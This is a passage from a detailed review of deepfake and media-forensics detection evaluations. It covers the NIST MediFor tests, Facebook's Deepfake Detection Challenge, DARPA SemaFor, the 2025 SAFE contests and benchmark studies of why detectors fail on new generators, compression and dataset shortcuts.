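The 0.99 and the 0.81 are both correct measurements, but the validation images were probably much too similar to the training images. The largest development set has about 38,000 images from only 432 journals, or nearly 90 per journal. If the researchers split the pool image by image, as their description suggests, the training set contained the same photograph as most validation images, at another stage of editing or with another setting. Three of the five development sets are also successive versions of one release, so some validation images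 may have been duplicates of training images. A network can do very well under these conditions by recognizing particular photographs, cameras or editing habits.

This was normal practice, and the team published the lower figure alongside the higher one. But without NIST's test, the only figure available would have been an AUC of 0.99. At a 5% false-positive rate, that AUC guarantees a detection rate of at least 80%, almost twice what the best systems achieved on the 2020 images.

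### Video and metadata

Four teams entered the 2018 video test, which included 323 manipulated and 713 untouched videos. The best AUC was 0.59. No team caught more than 13% of the manipulated videos at a 5% false-positive rate.

In 2020 NIST tested nine teams' systems on about 2,000 videos under two conditions. In one, the systems could use only the picture and sound, and in the other they could also read the file's metadata, such as the header that a camera or editing program writes.

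| 2020 video test | Best AUC | Detection rate at 5% false positives | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture and sound only | 0.921 | 26.9% | 5.4 |
| With metadata | 0.987 | 93.9% | 18.8 |

The first row shows real results with the same problem as the invented examples earlier, a high AUC but poor performance at low false-positive rates. A threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the genuine videos would miss 73% of the manipulated ones.

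Adding metadata more than tripled the detection rate, although only two teams entered that part of the test. But when a platform or messaging app re-encodes a video, it replaces the header, so a detector that used the header is left with the picture and sound, where the best system caught 27%. The rate may be lower for shared video, because that system has "video-codec" in its name and so probably relied on compression traces, which re-encoding also overwrites.

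The 94% is therefore a fair guess only for people who can get the original file. A court can order a party to hand over the phone, and an insurer can refuse a claim unless the customer sends the file straight from the camera. A platform receives the header at upload and could check it before discarding it, but many uploads have already been through another app.

Another problem, which also affects the image results, is that the untouched files in NIST's tests were camera originals, so every file that had passed through editing software was in the manipulated group. A header showing the use of an editing program was therefore very strong evidence of manipulation in the test, but it is weak evidence among ordinary uploads, since honest people trim clips and add captions all the time. I expect the false-positive rate of a metadata detector on a platform to be far above 5%, though NIST's test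 could not measure it.

Systems almost entirely failed to find the altered part of a video. On a subset of 117 videos, the best Matthews correlation coefficient for marking when the edit occurred was 0.003, where 0 is chance. Face swaps, the best-known type of deepfake, were the third hardest to detect of the ten kinds of video edit that Fiscus and colleagues compared.

### Letting a system decline to answer

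Some forensic methods work only on certain files. For example, a program that compares the lighting on faces cannot assess a landscape with no people in it. NIST therefore scored each system twice. Full scoring counted every file, and a system had to give a score even for files it flagged as unsuitable. Opt-in scoring counted only the files the system did not flag, and NIST reported the share of those files next to the result.

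The best opt-in AUC for images in 2020 was 0.855, compared with 0.81 under full scoring. The 0.855 came from a Purdue-Polimi system that scored 63% of the images and detected 47% of the manipulated images among them at a 5% false-positive rate.

The improvement is smaller than it looks, because the likelihood ratio rose only from 8.7 to 9.4. If the system declined manipulated and untouched images equally often, it caught 47% of the manipulated images among the 63% it answered for, or about 30% of all manipulated images. Purdue-Polimi's system caught 43.6% under full scoring. Declining did not help with video, where the best system answered for 68% of the files and its AUC and detection rate did not change.

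Opt-in scores are also hard to compare, because each system is scored only on the files it answers. Kitware's detector had an AUC of 0.954 on images with social-media processing, the highest figure in the image results, but it answered for only 27% of them. When one tool gives no answer, an examiner with a dozen tools can try another, but in bulk screening somebody still has to decide what to do with every unanswered file.

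### Compression, sharing and anti-forensics

NIST also wanted to know which factors make detection harder, but testing every combination was not feasible. Fiscus and colleagues calculated that testing 70 kinds of edit, at two settings each and with 125 examples per setting, would take 17,500 images if each image had one edit. The journals averaged about four edits in a row, and covering every sequence of four would take six billion images.

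The easier approach was selective scoring, which compares the untouched images with only the manipulated images that contain a given edit. Its weakness is that those manipulated images usually contain other edits too. Under NIST's *Media Forensics Challenge 2019 Evaluation Plan* (2018), an image with both a crop and a splice counts fully toward the detection score for crops, even if the detector reacted only to the splice.

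For the 2020 evaluation, NIST had datasets built in which one factor changed while the rest stayed the same. The published results rank the conditions for each detector from easiest (1) to hardest, then average those ranks across detectors. The averages show which conditions were harder, but not by how much.

The compression study used seven versions of the manipulated images. Three came from Photoshop at different quality levels, three from the program ImageMagick, and one had the original photograph's metadata copied into it. If the version made no difference, each would rank 4 on average.

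| Version | Average rank (1 = easiest to detect) |
|---|---|
| Photoshop, quality 6 | 2.74 |
| ImageMagick, quality 60 | 2.77 |
| Photoshop, quality 8 | 3.52 |
| Photoshop, quality 10 | 4.54 |
| ImageMagick, quality 80 | 4.58 |
| ImageMagick, quality 90 | 4.64 |
| Metadata copied from the original | 5.22 |

Heavier compression made manipulated images easier to detect, even though compression removes traces of editing. The likely explanation is again how the untouched images were handled. If only the manipulated images went through the extra compression, a detector could score well by picking up the compression instead of the edits.

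The social-media results have the same flaw. For video, the researchers compared an unshared copy with copies that had been through YouTube or simulated Facebook and Instagram processing. The unshared copy was harder to detect than the YouTube and Facebook copies but easier than the Instagram one. Nataraj and colleagues' detector had an AUC of 0.93 on images with social-media processing and only 0.73 on splices. These results don't show that sharing helps detection, because genuine files on a real platform have been through the same processing, so its traces no longer distinguish them from manipulated files. The image study compared five simulated routes through Facebook and Instagram, but its ranking had no unshared version. Images uploaded and downloaded by phone through Facebook were the easiest to detect, and those uploaded and downloaded by desktop were the hardest.

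The anti-forensic study is more informative because all of its versions started from the same manipulation. Anti-forensics is processing that hides the traces of an edit. The researchers blurred images, then added a camera's sensor noise pattern (PRNU), then added the traces typical of a camera model. The average ranks of the three versions were 1.44, 2.02 and 2.54, where higher means harder to detect and 2 would mean no effect. Each added layer made detection harder for most detectors. In the provenance task, all three search systems also had more trouble finding related images after anti-forensic processing.

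It is unclear how much harder these disguises make detection. Nataraj and colleagues' detector had an AUC of 0.83 on images with sensor-noise disguise, slightly above its overall 0.81. This is weak reassurance, because those images contained other edits that might have exposed them as fakes. The disguises were also general-purpose, and nobody in the study adjusted a fake against a particular detector until it passed.

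### Comparing the years

| | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images in the open test | 4,000 | 17,000 | 16,000 | 20,000 |
| Best AUC | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Best localization (MCC) | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Both the detectors and the images changed every year, so the rise in scores until 2019 and the later fall may not mean that detectors improved and then got worse. The 2016 starter images each had one main edit, the 2017 images had recorded sequences of edits, and the 2019 images added more advanced techniques, including edits made with GANs. Guan, Ghorbanian and colleagues warn in *NIST Open Media Forensics Challenge (OpenMFC)* that the yearly results are not directly comparable, because the datasets grew more complex. Detectors may have improved a great deal between 2018 and 2020 while the test got harder at about the same rate. NIST can check this by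 running the same containerized detector on each new dataset, since any drop in its score would then come from the data.

Within one year, the ranking of systems is much more trustworthy than any ranking pieced together from the teams' own papers, because all teams faced the same files and scoring without the answers. The false-positive rates are less trustworthy outside the test, because genuine files there are rarely camera originals. NIST's standard operating point, a 5% false-positive rate, was also far too lenient for screening. NIST used it alongside the AUC to rank systems, although the 14,156 untouched images of 2018 were enough to measure a rate of 0.1%, at which 14 images would be wrongly flagged.

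The tests also contained very little wholly synthetic media. NIST ran a separate GAN challenge in 2018, where the best AUC was 0.79 on images and 0.74 on video. The image set had 855 manipulated images, but 126 of them had no GAN edit at all, and many of the others combined GAN edits with ordinary ones such as color changes. A detector could succeed by picking up the color change, and Lee and colleagues advise caution in interpreting the results. The video set had only 50 manipulated videos and 68 untouched ones.

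Most of the GAN edits were also local. The GAN filled a hole in a photograph or made an object that an editor pasted into one. Every journal started from a camera photograph, so the design had no natural place for fully generated images. The AUC of 0.81 in 2020 was measured on edited photographs, most of them edited with ordinary software, and it gives little idea of how the same detectors would have done on fully generated images.

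## Later government programs and challenges scored on hidden data

While the last MediFor tests were under way, Facebook (now Meta) organized a contest to detect face-swap deepfakes. It announced the Deepfake Detection Challenge in September 2019 with Microsoft, the nonprofit Partnership on AI and researchers from eight universities, and offered $1 million in prizes. When the contest closed in March 2020, 2,114 teams had submitted 35,109 models, according to Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020).

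### The Deepfake Detection Challenge

Most earlier deepfake collections showed fewer than 100 people, many of whom had never agreed to appear. Facebook hired 3,426 actors who consented to having their faces swapped, and filmed them indoors and outdoors without professional lighting. It made most of the fakes with an autoencoder, the technique behind the popular face-swap programs of the time. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* explains that one encoder compresses pictures of both people in a swap, and a separate decoder for each person rebuilds their face. The shared encoder learns what the two faces have in common, such as pose and lighting. Feeding person A's compressed frame to person B's decoder produces B's face with A's pose and lighting. Each pair needed about a day of training on one graphics processor, so the 6,683 pairs took about 18 years of processor time.

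Teams received 119,154 ten-second clips for training, of which 100,000 were fakes. During the contest they could submit code to run on 4,000 other clips, and a public leaderboard showed the results. The final ranking depended on 10,000 clips that teams never received. Half showed actors from the same filming project who appeared in neither earlier set. The other half came from the internet and included genuine videos and deepfakes. Facebook added makeup tutorials and paintings, which might confuse a detector, and altered most of its own clips with effects such as blur, noise, text or a dog-face filter.

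The best model on the public leaderboard had an accuracy of 82.56%. Selim Seferbekov's winning model ranked fourth there and scored 65.18% on the hidden clips, where no team reached 70%. The runner-up had ranked 37th on the public leaderboard.

The contest ranked models by log loss, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. A model that answers 0.5 for every clip has a log loss of 0.693, and about 40% of the submissions did worse than that. The winner's results on the two halves of the hidden test were very different:

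| | Log loss | Typical probability given to the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Winner, clips filmed by Facebook | 0.198 | 82% |
| Winner, clips from the internet | 0.661 | 52% |
| Answering 0.5 every time | 0.693 | 50% |

Most of the drop from the public score probably came from the internet clips, which the public test lacked. Teams may also have tuned their models to the leaderboard, but that can't explain much of the drop, since the winner still did well on hidden clips like those in the public test.

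The winner's probabilities for internet clips were nearly worthless, but models could still rank those clips with some accuracy, reaching a best AUC of 0.734. Log loss rises sharply with confident mistakes (one error at 99% confidence has a loss of 4.6), so a model can rank files fairly well and still have a very poor log loss. Such a model needs recalibration on files like those it will be used on.

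The ranking was also more useful at strict thresholds than the accuracy suggests. At a threshold that caught 10% of the internet deepfakes, 98% of the winner's flags were correct. If half of the 5,000 internet clips were fakes, that is about 250 correct flags and five wrong ones, a false-positive rate of 0.2% and a likelihood ratio of 50. At those rates, the platform in the earlier example, with 1,000 fakes among a million daily files, would get about 100 correct flags and 2,000 wrong ones. That is still poor, but it is better than either detector in that example. The estimate rests on only about five wrongly flagged clips. Catching 90% of the internet deepfakes would have meant flagging about 77% of the genuine clips.

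None of the top entries used sensor noise or other camera traces. Meta suggested that either such methods don't work on this kind of material or few entrants used them. The winners adapted large image-recognition networks and often hid parts of each face during training so that the network couldn't rely on a single feature.

### What the Partnership on AI concluded

The Partnership on AI had a steering committee that included the BBC, *The New York Times*, Microsoft and the human rights group WITNESS. The partnership's *On AI & Media Integrity* describes how it helped shape the contest's scoring, leaderboard and rules on access to the models. The committee's conclusions came out in March 2020, before anyone knew the contest's results.

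The central recommendation of Partnership on AI's *A Report on the Deepfake Detection Challenge* is to give journalists and fact-checkers outside the largest technology companies better access to detection tools while keeping the tools from people who make malicious fakes. These aims conflict because forgers can get around detection more easily as it becomes more accessible. Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya (2021) later named this problem in *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* and concluded that there is no best way to handle it. According to Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research summary* (2020), the Partnership's report proposed a compromise of giving the code to trusted parties immediately, publishing the research, and releasing the code to everyone 6 to 12 months later. Facebook instead began helping the winners release their code when it announced the results.

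The Partnership also wanted scoring that reflects how rare fakes are. The contest's designers had devised such a measure, which counts each false positive many times over, but they ranked teams by log loss because the weighted measure gave tiny, noisy numbers. The Partnership recommended having people attack the detectors before release and holding contests often, because the technology changes within months.

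The Partnership's main caution in the report was that detectors should be used to choose which files people review, because a deepfake detector can work correctly and still pass a misleading video. In 2019, for example, somebody slowed down genuine footage of the US politician Nancy Pelosi, which made her look drunk. A deepfake detector ought to pass that video.

### SemaFor

DARPA's next program, Semantic Forensics or SemaFor, ran from 2020 to September 2024. In *Semantic Forensics (SemaFor)*, a presentation for prospective bidders, Turek (2019) described the best existing detectors as statistical, narrow, or both. DARPA's *SemaFor* explains that a forger with a little more data or computing power can often defeat a statistical test, but that generators of that period also made mistakes of meaning, such as giving a face mismatched earrings. DARPA also wanted to check whole news stories,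 whose text, pictures, video and sound can contradict one another.

Turek illustrated the program's three tasks with an invented story by "Bob Smith" of "NewsWire". It describes a vast, violent group protesting at the US Capitol on a rainy spring day.

- Detection is checking whether the parts of the story agree. The pictures do show a protest, but in the recording a speaker welcomes people to "this beautiful spring day" and the crowd cheers, which doesn't fit the rain or the violence.
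- Attribution is checking whether the story comes from its supposed source. Smith normally covers technology, the vocabulary suggests another writer, and NewsWire uses pictures differently.
- Characterization is judging whether somebody falsified the story to do harm. Signs of this are the number of contradictions, the unsupported word "violent" and the false credit to a respected outlet.

Each of these checks can wrongly flag an honest story. Reporters sometimes cover unfamiliar subjects or get the weather wrong. Turek's list of difficulties included software that misreads part of a story and so finds a contradiction that isn't there.

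The program also depended on generators continuing to make such mistakes. In DARPA (2021), Turek called it "a very tall order" for a generator to make a story's text and images agree. Five years later, Trapeznikov, Mancino-Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Reliable Synthetic Video Detection*, wrote that new generators increasingly defeat checks for semantic inconsistency. Errors of meaning seem to have been a temporary weakness, like the pixel traces they were meant to replace. Comparing a story with outside facts, such as weather records, should work for longer because a generator can't change those facts.

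Kitware, Purdue University, SRI International and the University of California, Berkeley led the teams that built the algorithms. Lockheed Martin built a prototype that combined them, and Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin to finish prototype system to detect and defeat disinformation* (2024) reported a $19.3 million order to finish it. Other companies, including NVIDIA, supplied new kinds of fakes, and PAR Government Systems ran the evaluations. The plan called for a test every eight months and set a target for each phase:

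| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 8% | 5% |
| Likelihood ratio | 8 | 10.6 | 18 |

Even the last target allows a 5% false-positive rate, which makes a detector nearly useless for bulk screening. The targets better suit an analyst who already has reason to doubt a file, or who wants help deciding what to read first, which was another of SemaFor's goals.

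DARPA does not appear to have published program-wide scores for SemaFor, so outsiders can't tell whether the program met its targets. *Synthetic Audio Forensics Evaluation (SAFE) Challenge* (Trapeznikov, Cummer and colleagues, 2025) reports that only the program's own teams could enter its evaluations. SemaFor left a much poorer public record than MediFor, whose tests NIST documented in detail.

DARPA's *Deepfake Defense Tech Ready for Commercialization, Transition* (2024) reported that MediFor and SemaFor had produced hundreds of analytics and methods, and announced an open-source catalog of those from SemaFor. It also announced AI FORCE, a series of public contests on detecting AI-generated images. AI FORCE counts a photograph edited without AI as authentic, a rule that suits platforms screening for synthetic images much better than MediFor's.

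In March 2025 DARPA signed an agreement with the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the nonprofit UL Research Institutes. Under the agreement, the institute took over AI FORCE and awards research grants to participants at academic conferences (DARPA, *Furthering deepfake defenses*, 2025). DARPA also hired the company Aptima to turn SemaFor's tools into commercial products, according to Biometric Update's *DARPA taps Aptima to bring media forensics to market amid deepfake surge*.

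### The SAFE challenges

The institute also sponsored two contests in 2025 under the name SAFE, one on synthetic speech and one on synthetic video. Researchers from the companies STR and Aptima and from Drexel University ran them and released no data, even for training.

Each team put its detector in a private online repository, with any code and model weights it needed. The contest's server installed the software and then disconnected from the internet, so the detector could not send the test files out or consult an outside service. The server then loaded the detector and the files and ran a script that wrote out a verdict and a score for each file. All the detectors ran on the same hardware under a time limit. Teams could submit five times a day in the audio contest and three times a day in the video contest, and after each run they saw results for only about half of the sources, under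 anonymous labels.

Many contests instead send out unlabeled test files, as NIST did with its open subset, and someone could label those files by eye. *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* describes a contest whose organizers gave participants only 24 hours with the files and rescored the top entries on a private set.

SAFE ranked teams by balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of genuine files that pass, so 0.5 is guessing. Each detector had to answer "real" or "generated" for every file, which meant that teams had to choose a threshold without seeing the data. The best teams' results were:

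| Test | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Balanced accuracy | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, as generated | 79% | 5% | 0.87 | about 16 |
| Speech, after compression and similar processing | 67% | 7% | 0.80 | about 10 |
| Speech, disguised on purpose | 39% | 8% | 0.66 | about 5 |
| Video, as generated | 84% | 12% | 0.86 | about 7 |
| Video, after ordinary processing | 66% | 18% | 0.74 | about 4 |

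### Speech

Twelve teams made more than 700 submissions to the audio contest. The test data contained speech from 13 generators and genuine recordings from 21 sources, including podcasts, phone calls, old radio broadcasts and digitized cassettes. A team from the Politecnico di Milano won all three tasks.

The organizers had adjusted the first task until two SemaFor detectors had a balanced accuracy of 0.83 on it, and only the winner beat that figure. This is the closest thing to a public score for SemaFor's audio work, but it is a poor one because the organizers chose the material to produce it.

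The winner had an overall false-positive rate of 5% but did much worse on a collection of Arabic speech. Its balanced accuracy there was 0.62, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 55% of the genuine clips. The organizers suspect that errors of this sort arose because a few major languages dominated the training data. The overall false-positive rate would badly mislead a newsroom that covers the Arab world.

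In the second and third tasks, the organizers processed only the synthetic speech, which makes the results hard to interpret, as in NIST's compression study. The winning detector did better than usual on synthetic speech that had passed through two neural codecs. The decoders in these codecs resemble those in speech generators, so the detector may have been reacting to the codec. If so, it would also flag genuine recordings compressed in the same way, but the test didn't include any.

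The disguises in the third task were car noise, reverberation, and playing the speech through a loudspeaker and recording it again. Re-recording alone cut the winner's balanced accuracy to 0.62.

### Video

The video contest drew 12 teams and more than 600 submissions over 90 days. It used 13 generators, including Kling 2.0 and Google's Veo 2, and 21 kinds of genuine footage, ranging from wildlife camera video to pre-digital film. For ten of the generators, the organizers made a new clip from a frame and a written description of each of 100 genuine videos. Genuine and synthetic clips showed similar scenes, so a detector couldn't succeed by learning which subjects people like to generate.

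This time the organizers processed both genuine and synthetic clips, so the false-positive rates are more informative. All 14 kinds of processing made detection harder. The leading teams' average AUC was 0.88 on unprocessed clips, 0.77 after recompression with the common H.264 codec, and 0.62 after someone filmed the clip off a screen. Filming off a screen also made detectors flag more genuine videos as fake, although the organizers had expected it to make fakes look genuine.

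A team from the University of Naples Federico II won, with an AUC of 0.93 on unprocessed clips. The runner-up's AUC was 0.92 overall but 0.49 on dashcam footage, which is no better than guessing. Trapeznikov and colleagues report that no detector could operate at a false-positive rate below 1%, and they conclude that screening at internet scale is still far off. The test had 1,064 genuine videos, so a 1% rate means wrongly flagging about 11 of them.

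Several leading teams made their own training fakes by running real videos through a generator's encoder and decoder. The result looks like the original but carries marks of the generator, so a detector trained to tell the two apart has to learn those marks. A team from Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea trained on just one generator, Wan 2.2, and still had an AUC of 0.88 on the whole test.

### Open tests at NIST and tools in Europe

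After MediFor, NIST opened its own evaluations to everyone as the Open Media Forensics Challenge (OpenMFC), using mostly MediFor's files from 2018 and 2019. According to NIST, more than 300 individuals and 150 organizations in 26 countries and regions had used the MediFor datasets by July 2021. Few of them entered the challenge, which has now closed.

The leaderboards that NIST last updated in June 2024 have few entries, and those for edited video and spliced images have none. On edited images, the top AUC is 0.99, from the team that had trained on the released answers, and the next team's best is 0.62. On deepfake and GAN images, the best AUC is 0.69, below the 0.79 that MediFor teams reached in 2018, according to *OpenMFC 2020-2021 Results* (Guan, Lee and colleagues, 2021). Ten of the 19 entries on the deepfake and GAN board have an AUC below 0.5, so they tended to score genuine images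 as more suspicious than fakes.

Deepfake video is the only task that shows progress. CERTH, a Greek research center, reached an AUC of 0.82 in June 2024, up from 0.74 in 2018. But the test has only 118 videos, and the fakes in it were six years old by then.

NIST GenAI began in 2024 with text. Some teams submit generated writing, and others submit detectors that must tell it from human writing. Each round can include new fakes from current models, so the evaluation should stay useful longer.

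The European Union has mostly paid for tools. InVID-WeVerify is a browser extension that journalists and fact-checkers use to split a video into still frames, search the web for earlier copies, read metadata and apply forensic filters. A later EU project, vera.ai, developed AI detectors for the same users. No single accuracy figure can describe such a toolkit, because the journalist makes the decision and a frame search depends on an older copy of the video being online. CERTH took part in these projects, so its result on NIST's video test roughly indicates how well one of their detector groups could do, at least on old fakes.

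In Britain, the Home Office, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the government's Accelerated Capability Environment and the Alan Turing Institute set up a separate Deepfake Detection Challenge. Identity Week's *ACE leads the Deepfake Detection Challenge* reports that 150 people attended and proposed problems that current tools should be able to handle. Starting from users' problems could correct a weakness of the Facebook contest, which defined its task around the fakes that Facebook could make. But a list of problems doesn't measure accuracy, so the British tools need to be scored on hidden data before anyone can compare them with others.

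### First attempts and aging scores

The winner of the SAFE audio contest had a balanced accuracy of 0.52 on its first submission, barely above guessing, and reached 0.87 only after many more submissions. No team scored above 0.65 on its first submission. Teams would normally leave these first scores out of a paper, but they may be the most useful numbers from the SAFE contests. With an open benchmark, a team can adjust its detector repeatedly before it publishes, and readers see only the final score. An agency that installs a detector usually has no answers to adjust it with, so its results may be closer to the first scores. Some first submissions may have been trial runs, though, which would make 0.52 too pessimistic.

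Teams also had to choose a threshold blind. One from Hangzhou Dianzi University caught 86% of the synthetic speech but flagged 51% of the genuine recordings. It argued that missing a fake usually does more harm than a false alarm, which may be true for a bank checking a single caller. Reporting only an AUC would have hidden the team's choice of threshold.

Repeated feedback can reveal information about a hidden test, even with anonymous labels. In the video contest, the leading teams' average AUC was 0.94 on the six generators that had appeared in the feedback and 0.84 on the seven that had not. The chance of scoring a random genuine clip above a random fake therefore rose from 6% to 16%, which is a big difference for anyone who has to act on the scores, although the organizers did not consider the gap large. Part of the gap comes from the withheld generators themselves, which included a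 talking-head model and computer-graphics scenes unlike anything in the feedback.

The same results give some idea of how quickly scores go out of date. The average AUC was 0.77 on Seedance 1 Pro, one of the newer generators in the video test, and 0.97 on Veo 2. In the audio contest, the winner's balanced accuracy was 0.97 on the well-known ElevenLabs and 0.71 on the newer Zonos. Newness doesn't fully explain these differences, since Runway's Gen-4 Turbo was also withheld from the feedback and was the easiest video generator to detect. Still, a score averaged over 2025's generators could be much too high or too low for a fake made a year later, and only a new test would show which.

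Scores from the Facebook contest became outdated for a more basic reason. The winning program starts by finding a face, so its accuracy in the contest has no bearing on whether it can detect a generated clip of an empty street.

Rerunning old detectors on new files would directly measure how much their accuracy changes with age. NIST could do this with the software containers from MediFor. The SAFE organizers can't, because they promised the teams privacy and never had access to the submitted code or models. They would have to ask the 2025 winners to enter again to find out how their detectors do on files from the generators of late 2026.

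## Laboratory experiments on why detectors fail on new material

Testing a detector on new files shows how much worse it performs but seldom why, because the generator, subject, compression and share of fakes usually change together. Laboratory experiments try to change one of these factors at a time.

In the standard experiment, researchers train a detector on genuine files and on fakes from one or a few generators. They then test it on new fakes from those generators and on fakes from generators absent from the training data. If nothing else differs between the two tests, the unfamiliar generators caused the drop in accuracy.

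Pagon, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?*, trained a basic classifier on genuine video clips and on fakes from one generator, Open-Sora. They then tested it on all 31 generators in AIGVDBench, a public collection of more than 440,000 videos. The AUC was 1.00 on Open-Sora and 0.925 on the median generator, but only 0.63 on Wan, so performance on a new generator can drop slightly or fall most of the way to chance (0.5).

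Validation scores can mislead here, as they did for Mayachitra's detector. Researchers train most face-swap detectors on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection whose training set has 720 genuine videos and 2,880 fakes made with four methods. Yermakov, Cech and colleagues (2025) found in *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks* that the collection's separate validation videos were so similar to the training videos that every version of a detector quickly reached its best score on them.

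### Marks that belong to one generator

Generators leave different marks, so a detector can learn the marks of the generators it was trained on and miss those of others. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box*, compared three versions of AIDE, an image detector, with the same network design but different training images. On GenImage, a collection from 2023, all three were more than 98% accurate. On a newer collection of fakes from 46 generators, the version trained on GenImage caught 53.5%, while the version trained on ProGAN, an early GAN, caught 4.7%. The training images must explain the difference.

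Ren and colleagues included AIDE in a much larger comparison, running 23 released versions of 16 image detectors on 12 collections that covered 291 generators. They did not retrain any detector and kept every threshold at 0.5, because most users install a detector as it comes. The best detector, Community Forensics, combines five models trained on a wide range of sources. Its average accuracy was 75% or 78% (both figures appear in the paper), and the worst detector's was 37.5%.

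A detector's rank on one collection did not reliably predict its rank on another. The rank correlation between pairs of collections ranged from 0.01 to 0.87, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Images from newer generators were also much harder to detect. Average accuracy fell from about 79% for generators released in 2020 and 2021 to about 38% for those from 2024. It was 18% for Adobe's Firefly v4 and 19% for Google's Imagen 4.

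These low figures are easy to misread. One detector scored 0.2% on a whole collection, although calling every image genuine would score 50% on a balanced one. Some collections therefore probably contain only fakes, in which case "accuracy" is the detection rate at a threshold of 0.5. A detector that gives new fakes a score of 0.4 and genuine images 0.1 would then get 0%, even though it separates them perfectly. So the decline by year reflects both a weaker ability to separate fakes from genuine images and thresholds that no longer fit. It may also reflect differences between the collections, since the newest generators appear in different ones from the oldest.

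Pagon and colleagues tried to predict which generators' fakes would be hard to detect. They used a general-purpose model to turn each file into a list of numbers, then measured how far each generator's output lay from the genuine training files and from the training fakes. Generators close to the training fakes were easier to detect. For video, the rank correlation between this measure and the AUC reached 0.94 at the model's best layer, though some correlation was to be expected because the classifier used the same lists of numbers. A benchmark with 31 generators may contain far fewer than 31 different challenges, because some generators' fakes closely resemble those in the training data.

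### Shortcuts in the data

A shortcut is a difference between the genuine and fake files in a collection that has nothing to do with forgery. If the genuine videos run at 30 frames a second and the fakes at 24, a detector can score perfectly by measuring the frame rate, but it will miss any fake converted to 30. Liu and colleagues say that mismatched frame rates and codecs account for part of the scores above 97% on popular video collections. They cite earlier work and didn't measure the effect themselves.

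In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured a shortcut. Their benchmark, RA-Bench, has 1,830 genuine clips of wars, disasters and other public events, and 16,056 fakes. Nine generators made the fakes, and each fake started from the first frame of a genuine clip and a written description. One detector they tested, Skyra, is a language model that accepts images and that its developers trained further to recognize fakes. Skyra receives 16 frames from a video, with each frame's time written beside it.

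One version of the detector Skyra caught 33.8% of the fakes from the generator Wan 2.2 when clip lengths varied. It caught 96.4% when Liang and colleagues generated the same scenes at a fixed length of about five seconds. Either the five-second fakes looked different or Skyra was reacting to the written times.

To test whether the detector Skyra relied on the written times that accompanied video frames, researchers replaced them with frame numbers. With the times, Skyra's detection rate across the benchmark was 48.6 percentage points higher for clips that ended at exactly 5.00 seconds than for other clips. With frame numbers, the gap shrank to 1.5 points, and Skyra's balanced accuracy fell from 68.5% to 54.4%, close to guessing. The pictures were identical in both runs, so the written times must have caused the difference. Skyra probably learned to rely on that cue because, in its training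 data, ending at exactly five seconds was correlated with the real-or-fake label.

Backgrounds and faces can act as shortcuts too. Yermakov and colleagues built 40 training sets from FaceForensics++, all with the same genuine videos and the same number of fakes. In 20 sets, every fake came from a genuine video in the set, so the two showed the same room and clothes. In the other 20, no fake had its original in the set, and a network could partly separate the classes by memorizing which rooms appeared in genuine videos. The detectors trained on pairs did better on videos from other collections, and they could be trained longer before their performance on those videos began to fall. The researchers found the same pattern with other networks and training sets. Pairing takes little extra work, because whoever makes a face swap already has the original video.

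### Reality Perception Gap

The Reality Perception Gap benchmark, which Liu and colleagues published in November 2026, blocks many of the shortcuts a detector could use and then varies only the re-encoding. It has 10,000 videos, about 70% of them fake. The researchers collected more than half of the source footage from YouTube (videos of crime, disasters and war, and surveillance footage) and took the rest from two general video collections. Three generators (Wan 2.2, Hunyuan 1.5 and LTX-2) made new clips from the first frame and a description of a genuine video. Other tools replaced a person, changed the lighting or extended a genuine clip.

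Liu and colleagues trimmed each genuine video to the length of a fake made from it. They converted everything to 24 frames a second, sped up or slowed down 40% of the clips, cropped the edges of 30% and removed the metadata. They kept the answers on a server that returns only overall scores.

The researchers then re-encoded every video, genuine or fake, 1, 5, 10 or 20 times. They imitated six platforms, including WhatsApp, TikTok and X, using settings they had measured on real uploads. About 40% of the videos were re-encoded once.

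At a 1% false-positive rate, WaveRep, which looks for fine pixel traces, had the highest detection rate of the 18 detectors, 14.1%, the rate used in the base-rate example above. Skyra-RL (another version of Skyra) caught 11.4%, and the other 16 caught 4% or less. D3, which looks at how the picture changes from frame to frame, had the highest AUC, 0.69, but caught only 1.3%, about the same as flagging 1% of files at random.

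Such poor results could mean that the benchmark is hard or that the detectors never worked. Liu and colleagues therefore ran some of the strongest detectors on AIGVDBench, on their own videos before any re-encoding, and on the same videos after up to 30 re-encodings. The AUCs for three of them were:

| Detector | AIGVDBench | New videos, before re-encoding | New videos, re-encoded repeatedly |
|---|---|---|---|
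| Skyra-RL | 0.74 | 0.63 | about 0.57 |
| WaveRep | 0.98 | 0.93 | near 0.5 |
| D3 | about 0.69 | about 0.69 | about 0.69 |

WaveRep lost little of its margin over guessing on new videos, but it lost nearly all of it when those videos were re-encoded. The last two columns use the same videos, so re-encoding alone caused the second loss. Skyra-RL lost nearly half of its margin on new videos before any re-encoding, and D3 was equally mediocre in every column.

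The change from the first column to the second is harder to interpret because the generators, the subjects and the genuine videos all changed. Liu and colleagues attribute Skyra-RL's fall from 0.74 to 0.63 to new generators and content, but part of it may instead come from losing a shortcut. Liang and colleagues found that Skyra-RL also relied on written times, which could no longer help once Liu and colleagues matched the lengths of genuine and fake clips.

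The pictures show why re-encoding hurt WaveRep. Before re-encoding, a frame generated by Wan 2.2 had faint scattered edges in smooth areas such as sky and smoke, and the genuine frame did not. After 20 re-encodings those edges were gone, and both frames had the same blocky marks from the codec. WaveRep's developers designed it to use detail that survives compression better than the finest detail does, which helps after one re-encoding but not after five. Further re-encoding hardly changed any detector's AUC.

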